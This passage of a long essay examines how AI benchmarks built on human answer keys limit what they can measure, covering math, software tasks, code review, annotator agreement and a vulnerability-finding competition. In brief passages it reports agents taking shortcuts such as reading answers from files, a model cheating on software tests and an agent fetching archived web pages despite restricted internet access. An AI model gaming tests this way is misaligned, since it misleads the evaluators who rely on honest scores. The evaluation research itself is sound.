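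Tier 4 has since become saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the new model scored 98% on it. Epoch AI has published two of the 43 remaining problems and normally scores models on the other 41, so this would mean 40 right answers, or 97.6%. A score that high would have been a sign of the model reproducing wrong answers under the old answer key, but with the corrected key it means the model can solve almost every problem in Tier 4. A rival that solved all 41 would be only one problem ahead, and the margin of error on 40 out of 41 runs from about 87% to nearly 100%.

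Harder problems would leave room for further progress, and some already exist. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on 68 open conjectures, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

A high score on Tier 4 could also come from having seen the problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. The earlier results showed no sign of an advantage, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. But with so few problems, that difference could be chance, and a moderate advantage could easily go unnoticed.

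The correction also shows that the label limit can move. As with unlisted bugs, people could confirm errors they had missed once the AI-assisted review pointed them out. This works less well if the review looks mainly at problems where models disagree with the answer key, because it is likely to miss errors that the models share with the problem's author.

### What a saturated benchmark can still measure

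Correcting a benchmark doesn't always reopen a gap between the best systems. CORE-Bench gives an AI agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce particular results. The researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted an agent that got a near-perfect score on the hardest version. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues then searched the logs of strong agents for faults in its 45 tasks (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026). They found 15 task errors, including wrong reference answers and impossible tasks, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file instead of running the code.

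Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to run into these problems. The same thing seems to happen with other benchmarks, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, where researchers found impossible tasks. Stronger systems are better at exposing a benchmark's faults, which is a practical reason to keep examining the benchmark after scores have stopped rising.

Nadgir and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. One agent got all of them right and several others missed only one. On a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original didn't cover, the leading agents were again too close to tell apart, so the faults weren't what had brought the scores together. It's also unclear how an agent could be superhuman in accuracy at such a task, since there is nothing left to get right once it has reproduced the result.

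The agents still differed in other ways. Two of them scored 97.4%, but one cost about 60% less to run. Results also depended on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. GPT-5.4 got 94.9% of the tasks right with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Agents also underestimated their own work. Across repeated runs, they passed 93% of the time, but their stated confidence averaged 32%.

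Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised trial in which five people reproduced results from 20 papers, with or without an agent's help. Sessions with an agent took about half as long. The true saving may be larger, because a fifth of the unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit before the person finished. The trial doesn't measure how far the agents are above human level. But time saved can keep growing after accuracy reaches 100%, so it is useful to measure once every system gets the right answer.

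### Human time as a measuring scale

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, measures the length of each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the agent's 50% time horizon. Automatic checks decide whether the agent has succeeded, so its answers don't have to match anyone's opinion.

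A blog review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describes how METR measured the human times. METR paid people to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, the task counts as four hours long.

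METR then runs an agent on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

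To estimate h well, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, some that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that there are few of the second kind for the newest models. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. With five tasks, one extra success changes the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. This is the main reason METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

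METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how uncertain estimates are even below that point. The choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and for recent models, fitting another reasonable curve can lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%. The treatment of cheating can matter more. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on whether successes it got by cheating count.

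Human completion times are hard to get for the longer tasks that would seem to fix this apparent saturation. If people must stop after eight hours, METR can't time anyone on a 16-hour task from start to finish and has to estimate its length. If METR instead had three people finish a 100-hour task, that would take 300 hours of skilled work. Fifty such tasks would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person, not counting failed attempts.

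The meaning of a long human time is also somewhat uncertain. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that fewer people can complete the tasks as they get longer, and that a 16-hour task may amount to two eight-hour tasks done one after the other. If only the best programmers finish a task, its length reflects their speed, while the length of an easier task reflects the speed of a much wider group. An hour at the top of the scale may then represent more difficulty than an hour at the bottom. A task that no person can finish has no human time, so it can't be placed on METR's scale. Romero and colleagues' difficulty scale has the same gap.

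This limit differs from the one set by a human answer key. An agent that solves a task in a way no programmer would have thought of still passes the check, so it never loses points for being better than people. But METR can't tell how far the agent's ability extends beyond the longest tasks.

### Who will write the harder questions?

Harder problems, longer tasks and better answer keys all seem to need more expert work. Esposito and Zhang argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that expert work is the scarce input in evaluation. In their model, an item is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems, so as systems improve, useful items get harder to write and fewer people can write them. They say that adding ordinary annotators doesn't help much, because even ten thousand would mostly write questions that the best systems can already answer.

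Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a new item rises ever faster with its difficulty. They support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. In all four fields, people earned on average about 15 to 25% more per hour from AI training and evaluation tasks than from their main jobs. This extra pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after controlling for field, credentials and experience.

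The data come from micro1, a company that recruits experts and supplies them for this kind of work, so it stands to gain if AI developers believe that expert judgement is scarce. The data show that harder tasks paid better on one platform, but the argument also needs evidence of how quickly the cost of a good benchmark question rises as models improve, which the data don't provide. Many of the tasks may have had nothing to do with benchmarks.

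The general point is still plausible, and the FrontierMath correction gives it some support, since Epoch AI needed people to confirm what the review had flagged. But the correction also suggests that hiring more experts isn't the only option. Experts had already vetted those problems and missed many errors that an AI-assisted review later flagged. If models can do much of the searching for errors, the same few mathematicians can check many more problems.

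## What do human answer keys miss in AI code review?

Developers who work on the same software usually submit each change as a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add or remove. Colleagues check it for bugs and suggest improvements, and the developer revises the change before merging it into the main code. AI tools now write many of these review comments. Researchers have scored the AI comments against several kinds of evidence, including what human reviewers wrote, which bugs turned up later, and which suggestions the developer acted on.

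To compare these labels, suppose a change to an online shop's payment code contains a bug that charges one customer for another's order, but only when the two pay at the same moment. An AI reviewer notices the bug, but none of the human reviewers do. Whether the AI reviewer gets any credit depends on the answer key.

### Comments from human reviewers

The simplest answer key is the set of comments that human reviewers wrote on the change. For *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) collected 350 merged pull requests from 65 open-source projects and tested eight models on 100 of them. A language model matched the models' comments with the human ones. According to the abstract, models that saw only the changed lines and a short summary found 15–31% of the issues the reviewers had raised, though the detailed results range from 21% to 31%. Kumar concludes that AI code review "remains far below human expert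 performance".

The result does show that the models missed many things that people noticed. If the reviewers' comments were right, even the best model missed more than two-thirds of the problems they raised. That matters to a team that wants an AI tool to replace its reviewers and make the same comments.

The comparison with experts is much weaker, because no expert took the test. The people who wrote the comments would score 100% because their comments are the answer key. Kumar estimates that models are 20 to 40 percentage points behind people, but this assumes that a second human reviewer would find 50–70% of the issues, a range from earlier literature. A second reviewer might find fewer in these pull requests, since the comments on one change can come from several people, and some may be matters of taste.

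An AI reviewer can get a low score even if it is better than the human reviewers. Suppose a change has 20 real problems. The human reviewers and an AI reviewer each find eight, but only two are the same. The AI reviewer's recall against the human comments is 25%. The humans' recall would also be 25% if the AI reviewer's findings were used as the key. If the AI reviewer had instead found those two problems plus all 12 that the humans missed, its recall against the human comments would still be 25%.

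The choice of pull requests also favours the human reviewers. Kumar kept only pull requests with at least two substantive human comments, which excluded any where the reviewers missed bugs and said nothing. The reviewers could also explore the whole project, while the models got at most about 2,500 tokens, or a few pages of text.

Kumar acknowledges that human reviews aren't exhaustive. The judge therefore marks a comment as confirmed if it matches a human comment, plausible if it is correct but no human made it, and fabricated if it is false. The warning about the payment bug would be plausible. Plausible comments don't count as hallucinations, but they add very little to the score. Of the 0.95 points available overall, 0.60 are for recall, similarity to the matching human comments, and the share of the AI's comments that match a human one. An AI reviewer whose findings were all real and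 new would get none of those 0.60 points, and it would be penalized for having more than 70% of its comments marked plausible.

The share of fabricated comments is more informative about the models, because the judge checks each claim against the code. It ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama 3.3 70B. It depends on the judge's ability, but not on which problems the human reviewers mentioned.

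A key can also include bugs that an AI tool found first. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the AI reviewer that OpenAI trained for its coding tool Codex. They measured how many known bugs the reviewer found with different amounts of thinking time. An earlier AI reviewer had pointed out these bugs in its comments and people had then confirmed them, so people didn't have to discover the bugs themselves.

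But the list was still fixed before the test began. Trębacz and colleagues point out that if extra time leads the reviewer to something new, the test can't show whether it is correct without more human input. So if recall stops rising as the budget grows, the extra thinking may be achieving nothing, or it may be producing findings outside the list.

### Turning comments into tests

It isn't always clear whether two comments raise the same issue. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, avoid this judgment by turning human comments into tests. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, starts with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests. A language model discards comments that don't describe a checkable problem and tries to write a test for each of the others. The test must fail on the code the reviewer saw and pass on the developer's fixed code. A coding agent, an AI system that edits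 code, then gets the human comment and tries to fix the problem without seeing the test. If the agent fails, the comment is removed. This leaves 234 comments from 184 pull requests.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues score AI reviewers by giving each one's comments to the same coding agent and running tests on the revised code. The four tools they tried each passed between 20% and 32% of the tests, and together they passed 41.5%, counting a test if any tool passed it. Human reviewers are listed at 100% because the benchmark includes only human comments that led the coding agent to a passing fix.

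Scoring is now mechanical, but the set of issues still comes from people. Nobody mentioned the payment bug, so it has no test, and finding it doesn't raise an AI reviewer's score. The set also leaves out problems from the original comments if the models couldn't write a test or a fix for them. Subtle problems seem more likely to be left out this way than obvious ones.

Of the 234 tests, 42 run the code and 192 only inspect its text or structure. In one pull request, a developer had limited some database entries to 200 characters. A human reviewer worried about running out of space and asked for a TextField, which doesn't have that limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, noticed the same problem but suggested a higher limit. Its suggestion failed because the test looked for TextField in the code. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues see this as a strength of the method, because only the human's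 suggestion fully solved the problem. That is fair in this case, but a test like this would also fail a better solution that the reviewer hadn't thought of.

The comparison between tools also depends on the type of test. On the 42 tests that run the code, three tools passed 16 each and the fourth passed 13. On the rest, Claude Code passed 31% and Codex 16%. Claude Code wrote about four times as many comments as Codex, which gave it more chances to match a human concern, and the benchmark has no penalty for wrong comments.

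Two annotators also read 92 of the tools' comments, on six pull requests, and judged 84% of them useful. The sample is small, and "useful" covers suggested improvements as well as bugs, but the result suggests that the tools fail most of the tests largely because they raise different concerns from the human reviewers. For example, the tools commented more on unusual inputs and missing tests, and less on design and documentation. Claude Code averaged 7.3 comments per pull request and the answer key averages 1.3 issues, so most of its comments had to fall outside the key, whether they were right or wrong.

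### Bugs that got past the reviewers

After a developer fixes a bug that reviewers missed, researchers can trace it to the change that introduced it and test whether an AI reviewer would have caught it there. The label then includes information that the original reviewers didn't have.

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) contains 584 review tasks built from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and their fixes. A standard command, git blame, identifies which earlier change added the lines that a fix removed. A language model then compares each of an AI reviewer's comments with the known bug and classifies it as a hit, a valid suggestion or noise.

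The middle class, for valid suggestions, gives a reviewer some credit for findings outside the key. But it would group a second real bug with advice about style, and only the language model's classification separates valid suggestions from noise. Pereira and colleagues say their key may not list every issue in a change. They also discard any bug that a language model classifies as one nobody could reasonably have detected during review. This makes the test fairer to current tools, but it may exclude bugs that an exceptionally good reviewer would have found.

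*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares bugs that reviewers caught with bugs they missed. The public part of its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the developer fixed it before merging. In the other half, reviewers missed the bug and somebody fixed it after merging. The AI reviewer gets a copy of the project from the time of the review, with no hint that the change contains a bug, and ranks its findings by severity. Three language models vote on whether a finding matches the known bug.

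The best agent was Claude Opus 5, running in the command-line version of GitHub Copilot. Its top five findings included 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A key made of review comments couldn't have produced the second figure. The original reviewers caught none of the bugs in that second group, so the agent did better on them than the reviewers had. If the payment bug had led to wrong charges and a developer had traced them to this change, the AI reviewer would get credit for its warning.

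This doesn't make the agent a better reviewer overall. By design, the human reviewers score 100% on the half of the benchmark made up of bugs they caught and 0% on the half made up of bugs they missed. Yang and colleagues report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, the agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The 50% comes from putting 500 tasks in each half, and the 82.1% is that 50% plus the 32.1 points the agent adds by catching 64.2% of the missed bugs. If the benchmark had 800 caught bugs and 200 missed ones, the same agent would score about 77% and the humans 80%. The agent scores higher than the humans only when they caught less than about 76% of the bugs in the benchmark.

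Yang and colleagues say they came across the two kinds of bug about equally often while building the benchmark. But they sampled and filtered the two kinds differently, so this isn't a good estimate of how many bugs reviewers catch in practice.

It is also unclear how well a fresh human reviewer would do on the missed bugs, because nobody tested this. The benchmark includes these tasks because the original reviewers missed the bugs. Those reviewers may have been busy or thought somebody else had checked. Another expert given the same change and an hour to look for bugs might find many of them.

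The selection of bugs may also partly explain which types people seem to miss. Compared with the agents, human reviewers did relatively better on code that would be hard to maintain and relatively worse on severe bugs. But a minor bug that gets past review may never be reported, while a severe one probably will be. The missed bugs in the benchmark would then tend to be severe even if reviewers caught both kinds equally well.

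CRBugBench measures only recall, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the agents raise. On changes with a missed bug, Claude Opus 5 made an average of 6.8 findings, and its top ten included the known bug 68.6% of the time. That leaves roughly six findings per change that nobody checked. They could be false alarms, trivial complaints or real bugs that no one has found yet. Any such bugs would be the best evidence of ability beyond the reviewers', but the score doesn't count them.

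The agents might also have done well partly because they had seen the bug fixes in training, since the projects are public. Yang and colleagues built another 800 tasks from a large company's private code, which the models can't have seen, and performance was up to 25.5% lower. Fewer of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. Unfamiliar code or memory of public fixes could explain some of the rest. The team restricted internet access and found no cheating in the agents' logs, although Claude Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages on one task.

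Label errors may soon matter here as well. The team checked 40 tasks and judged 37 valid (92.5%, with an uncertainty range of about 80% to 97%), meaning that the bug was real and a reviewer could have detected it. Claude Opus 5's top ten findings already include 86% of the bugs that reviewers caught. If the labels in that half are about as good as those in the sample, a better agent couldn't score much higher.

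Better labels would still leave out bugs that nobody has noticed. For example, a shop's code might make a wrong charge when two customers pay at the same moment. If that rarely happens, the bug could remain in the code for years. Until somebody traces a wrong charge back to it, an AI reviewer's warning about the bug won't match any label.

### Suggestions that developers act on

*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) counts an AI suggestion as useful only if the developer changes the code to address it. Every day, the benchmark's software searches GitHub for merged pull requests with comments from an AI reviewer. A language model lists the AI's suggestions and the problems that developers addressed afterwards, then matches the two lists. The problems that developers addressed serve as the known issues for calculating precision and recall. The data cover more than 500,000 pull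 requests and 18 tools.

The team developed this method partly because of gaps they found in a conventional key, which lists 136 issues that experts identified in 50 pull requests. Repeated passes over the same pull requests kept turning up real issues that earlier passes had missed, with no sign that the list was nearing completion. Among the comments of 20 AI tools, the team also found 41 concerns that at least three independent families of tools had raised but the key didn't include. If all 41 were real, the key would have contained at most 77% of the issues.

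Tools can agree and still be wrong. On one CRBugBench task, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described its intended behavior. But Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues inspected the largest clusters by hand and found that many contained genuine bugs. Ten tools reported the same off-by-one error, and five reported a security hole that would let attackers run their own scripts on a web page. These are real cases of the problem in the earlier ten-bug example. Other clusters were minor points that the experts may have left out on purpose.

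The key also included issues that arguably didn't belong there. All 20 tools missed the same six listed issues, four of which were minor points of style. At least three other labels were wrong or debatable. One was a complaint about using a Python 3.13 feature in a project meant to run on that version.

When the label is the developer's response, the AI reviewer can get credit for findings that are missing from every list. It can get credit for the payment bug even if nobody had noticed it before, as long as the developer reads the warning, believes it and changes the code.

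There is some evidence that developers' responses reflect the quality of the advice. Experts assessed 150 AI comments without knowing how developers had responded, and about 61% of the comments identified real issues. Across 11 tools, those with more accurate comments by this measure also tended to have higher precision in the GitHub data (rank correlation 0.69), though some tools had only six or seven comments in the sample. The 61% includes 55 comments that the experts rated only partly accurate. The team counted these as real issues because the experts' notes said a later change had already fixed the problem.

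The ranking of tools by precision also had a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking on the 50 pull requests, but the margin of error runs from 0.12 to 0.94. Rankings by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, didn't agree at all. The evidence suggests that tools whose advice developers follow tend to be more accurate. It gives much less support for assuming that a particular suggestion was right because a developer followed it.

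A larger problem is that more than half of the pull requests show no human activity after the AI's review. The advice may have been useless, or nobody may have read it. The default filters remove these and some other cases, leaving 41% of the data. Tools rank similarly under looser and stricter filters, so the results probably don't depend on the choice of filter. Even in the remaining data, a suggestion looks useless if the developer agrees with it but leaves it for a later pull request.

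A developer's decision to act on advice is also a human judgement. Accepting a suggestion to rename a variable takes little effort, but checking a warning about two simultaneous payments takes real work, and a hurried developer may dismiss it. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues recognise that developers might act on easy suggestions rather than useful ones, and that even very consistent data would not reveal this. A developer may also follow bad advice because it sounds convincing. This is a bigger concern when an AI reviewer is much better than the developers it advises, because they would find it harder to tell which of its unfamiliar warnings are right.

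OpenAI's figures have the same ambiguity. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers there change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The other 47.3% could include false alarms, correct comments that weren't worth the effort, and correct comments the developer didn't believe.

They also describe how to decide which findings the reviewer should mention:

expected value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

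If a finding has a 60% chance of being right and would save five hours of work, but takes a developer four hours to check, reporting it loses an hour on average (0.6 × 5 − 4 = −1), even if false alarms do no other harm. If checking takes ten minutes, the reviewer should report it. Weighing findings this way makes sense for a working tool, because developers stop using reviewers that waste their time. But a reviewer tuned this way may omit the findings that are hardest for people to check, so its comments would understate what the model can detect.

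CodeReviewBench also has commercial ties. Most of the team works at Martian, which maintains the benchmark. One member works at Greptile and another at Augment, and both companies develop tools that the benchmark evaluates. The list of 136 issues builds on data from those two companies, though the team audited and revised that data and has published its code. These ties are mainly a reason to be cautious about the rankings. Outsiders can more easily check the gaps in the expert list, although those gaps also support the team's case for its own method.

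An AI reviewer can make a finding less dependent on the developer's judgement by running the code. On one CRBugBench task, Claude Opus 5 installed the program's build tools and showed that the built version lacked a file it needed. For the payment bug, a short script that makes two payments at once and produces a wrong charge would be much harder to dismiss than a written warning. But running code made up only about 8% of the agents' steps in that study, while reading and searching made up 75%.

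## Can people certify a system that is better than they are?

A score against a single answer key can't show that a system is better than whoever wrote the key. But evaluators can also ask several annotators to label each item, pay somebody to look longer at the disputed items, hide a bug in a program, or have experts compare two finished pieces of work. Some of these methods can show that a system is better than the people who supplied the evidence, though each depends on an assumption that may be false.

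### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Suppose two annotators sort the same comments into insulting and harmless, and agree on 90.5% of them. Assume that they are equally accurate, that they are right more often than not, and that their mistakes are independent. If each is wrong on a share e of the comments, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

This comes to 90.5% when e is 5%, so each annotator is 95% accurate. The calculation doesn't require knowing the true answer for any comment.

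A system then labels the same comments and agrees with each annotator 94.1% of the time. The earlier formula for independent errors, agreement = (1 − e) − m(1 − 2e), gives the system an error rate m of 1%. So two people who are each 95% accurate have shown that the system is 99% accurate.

The annotators don't have to be equally accurate. If two raters with accuracies a and b make independent mistakes, then:

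2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Two annotators and a system make three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies.

These accuracy estimates depend on the raters' mistakes being independent. Suppose all the answers stay the same, but on 5% of the comments, all three raters were wrong when they seemed to be right. The rates of agreement don't change, but everyone's true accuracy is five points lower, at 90% for the annotators and 94% for the system.

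The ranking can be wrong too. The annotators disagree on 9.5% of the comments, and on each of these the system's label must match one of theirs. If its mistakes are independent of theirs, it nearly always matches the annotator who is right. But if it makes the same mistakes as a careless reader, it might match the mistaken annotator on 6% of all comments. It would then be about 93% accurate, worse than either annotator, yet the rates of agreement could be exactly the same.

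With only one label per item, there is no agreement between annotators to work from. Choi and colleagues apply their formula for AI judges to a person who marks each of a system's answers as right or wrong. With s and α again standing for the shares of correct and wrong answers accepted, the system's true accuracy is:

θ = (share accepted − α) / (s − α)

Suppose the person accepts 90% of the answers. If they never make a mistake, θ is 90%. If they accept only 92% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, θ is about 98%. If they accept every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, θ is 80%. The marks alone can't distinguish these cases. An evaluator can estimate s and α from answers already known to be right or wrong, but the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to θ. With 100 known correct answers, the 98% estimate would have a margin of error of about six points, however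 many other answers the person marked.

### A proof with weaker assumptions

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu calculate an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the system's, without assuming that mistakes are independent. If the system's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, the system must be more accurate than the average annotator.

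The upper bound uses the fact that two annotators agree whenever both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that if one annotator is right about an item, the other is at least as likely as usual to be right. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies, so for equally accurate annotators:

accuracy ≤ √agreement

In the example, the square root of 90.5% is 95.1%, just above the annotators' true accuracy of 95%. Mistakes that the annotators share increase their agreement, so the bound overstates their accuracy by more.

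The lower bound is the system's agreement with the annotators' majority vote. It holds if, on items the majority gets wrong, the system gives the true answer at least as often as it repeats the majority's mistake. In the earlier notation, measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy by k − r, so the bound holds only if r is at least k.

With one annotator as the reference, the 99% accurate system has a lower bound of only 94.1%, which isn't enough. With three such annotators, the majority is wrong on only about 0.7% of the comments, and the system agrees with it 98.3% of the time. That is above 95.1%, so the system passes, although Xu and colleagues' rather cautious formula requires about 4,200 comments to establish this with 95% confidence. The result shows that the system is better than the average member of the panel but not that it beats the panel's majority vote, so it is consistent with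 the earlier limit.

The method can still fail badly on trick questions. Suppose each annotator is right on only 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions, with independent mistakes. The majority vote of three annotators is then right on about 35%. A system that copies the majority agrees with it 100% of the time, which exceeds the 72% upper bound on the annotators' accuracy, so the method would certify a system that is worse than the average annotator.

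Real systems may come close to violating the condition. Where the original label on a relabelled ImageNet-Hard photograph was wrong, Guo's best classifier repeated that label almost as often as it gave a correct answer.

Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on two tasks with known answers. For each task, they generated 100 pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes and asked ten online workers which colour, or which shape, was most common. The workers averaged 83.6% on colours and 54.2% on shapes. Both assumptions held, and the method clearly identified the better of two models as superhuman with more than four workers for colours or more than six for shapes. But the models detected and counted the objects in the pictures, so they had little chance to learn the workers' mistakes. A model trained on human labels would be a harder test of the assumptions.

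They then applied the method to language benchmarks whose true answers nobody knows. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the best model agreed with the combined labels of five annotators 91.9% of the time. The annotators' estimated upper bound was 87.9%, and the method gave 99.99% confidence that the model was better. On a test of positive and negative sentiment, the best model also scored above the bound, but the confidence was only 62%. On a test with five grades of sentiment, no model reached the bound.

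The 99.99% also depends on an approximation. The upper bound that Xu and colleagues prove is looser, 90.4% on SNLI, and using it in their formula lowers the confidence to roughly 71%. The approximation is reasonable if the annotators are about equally accurate, so 71% is probably too pessimistic. A bigger problem is that both confidence figures account only for sampling error, not for the chance that the model learned the majority's mistakes from its training labels. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of items with known true answers, which requires a better source of answers than the annotators.

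### More time and narrower questions

Better answers can also come from people, if they have more time or better tools than the annotators did. Adjudication limits this extra effort to the items that affect the comparison. The evaluator takes the items on which the system and an annotator disagree, hides the source of each answer, and asks a more careful person or panel to decide. In the two-class example, with independent mistakes, the system and one annotator would disagree on about 59 of 1,000 comments. A perfect adjudicator would side with the system on about 50 of them and with the annotator on about 9, so the system would lead by about 4 percentage points.

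Shared mistakes don't affect this comparison. If the system and the annotator both get a comment wrong, both lose a point and the difference between their scores stays the same. Adjudication can therefore show that a system is better than the annotator even if nobody discovers their shared mistakes, but it can't show how accurate either of them is.

The adjudicator still has to recognise the right answer. An adjudicator who tends to make the same mistakes as the annotator will side with the annotator too often and make the system look worse than it is. One who relies on an AI model similar to the system may make the system look better than it is, which is more worrying if the aim is to certify it.

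People can sometimes rule out wrong answers even when nobody can give the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgements to estimate a system's accuracy. For questions with K possible answers, the evaluator recruits one specialist for each answer. For each question, the evaluator asks a randomly chosen specialist whether theirs is the right answer. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out one answer.

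Because the specialist is picked at random, every wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out. A system that answers wrongly will therefore choose the ruled-out answer one time in K − 1 on average. If q is the share of these questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer, then:

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 97% of the time is 91% accurate.

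A complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one, so more are needed for the same precision. The number required is 1 + (K − 2)/A times the number of ordinary labels, where K is the number of options per question and A is the system's accuracy. That is about 3.2 times as many for the system above, but 71 times as many for a system that is right on only 20% of questions with 16 options.

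Yin and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 nano on MMLU-Pro. Over three runs with 300 complementary labels each, the average estimate was 77.0%, close to the 78.0% from the full answer key, but the runs varied a lot (standard deviation 12.5 points). Combining complementary and ordinary labels gave 78.0% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 1.7 for ordinary labels alone. On medical abstracts, complementary labels gave 68.8% and ordinary labels 70.4%. The method did poorly on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where complementary labels gave 10.8%, with a typical error of about 16 points, and ordinary labels gave 19.4%.

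No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the complementary labels from the known answers, so the results test the arithmetic but not whether specialists can reliably rule out wrong answers. If specialists wrongly reject the true answer 5% of the time, a perfect system will score about 95%, so label errors again limit what the benchmark can measure. Still, "is this heart disease?" is usually an easier question for a cardiologist than "what disease is this?", so the limit should be higher than if one doctor had to name the disease.

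### Planting the answer

People can set problems that they couldn't solve themselves and still know the answers. For example, a programmer who deletes a check on the length of an input knows exactly where the program has become unsafe, while a reviewer may have to search hundreds of thousands of lines to find the same place. People can then score a system on how many of the planted bugs it finds.

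The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, did this on a large scale. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final in August 2025, in which AI systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects and contained 63 known security vulnerabilities. A system could prove that it had found one by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, so no one had to judge its explanation.

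According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams in the final together found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%. Some early reports of the final, such as CyberScoop's, gave lower percentages because the organisers had first counted 70 vulnerabilities.

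Planting flaws puts ones on the list that reviewers or tools might never have noticed, such as the nine that every team missed. But DARPA's results don't include a score for human experts searching the same code, so they don't show whether the systems were better than people.

The teams also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, later put the number at 27. We can't calculate recall on these without knowing how many the code contains, but the planted bugs suggest a way to estimate it. The teams found 86% of the planted bugs, so if real vulnerabilities were equally easy to find, 27 finds would imply about 31 in total.

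Real bugs are probably harder to find than planted ones. Most of these projects had been through years of automated testing, which would have removed many of the easy bugs, but the planted bugs were new and had not been through it. So the true total is likely to be higher than 31, and the systems' recall on real bugs is likely to be lower than 86%.

The organisers tried to make the planted bugs realistic. Experts wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities, and the bugs covered 34 types of weakness. The test also included a few real bugs that turned up while the organisers were preparing it. But in the challenges based on a single code change, a system could have used length as a clue to which changes had a known vulnerability. Those changes were at most 1,407 lines long, while the eight with nothing planted ranged from 3,200 lines to more than a million.

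The patches also suggest that success on planted bugs may not carry over to real ones. DARPA reports similar success on planted bugs in the programming languages C and Java. Of the 18 real vulnerabilities, however, the teams patched 11 of the 12 in Java and none of the six in C, though six is a small sample. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers checked the patches by hand after the competition, so judging them also required people.

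Planting bugs works best when they leave clear evidence. The payment bug from the earlier example charges the wrong customer without crashing anything, so a test that looks for crashes would miss it. People can plant only the kinds of bugs they can think of, so a system that discovers a new kind of vulnerability would get no credit for it when scored against the planted list.

### Comparing a system's work with an expert's

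Experts can often tell which of two reports is better without being able to write the better one. *GDPval* (2025) uses this to test AI systems on professional tasks, such as preparing a profit-and-loss report for a music tour. An expert in the field compares the system's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. The expert judges which is better rather than how closely the system's work matches the professional's, so a system can be rated higher for doing something the professional didn't do.

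The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Much stronger models have come out since. Counting ties as successes favours the model, because it would score 100% if the graders saw no difference between any of the pairs. Comparing wins with losses and leaving out ties would be a fairer test of whether a model is better than the professionals.

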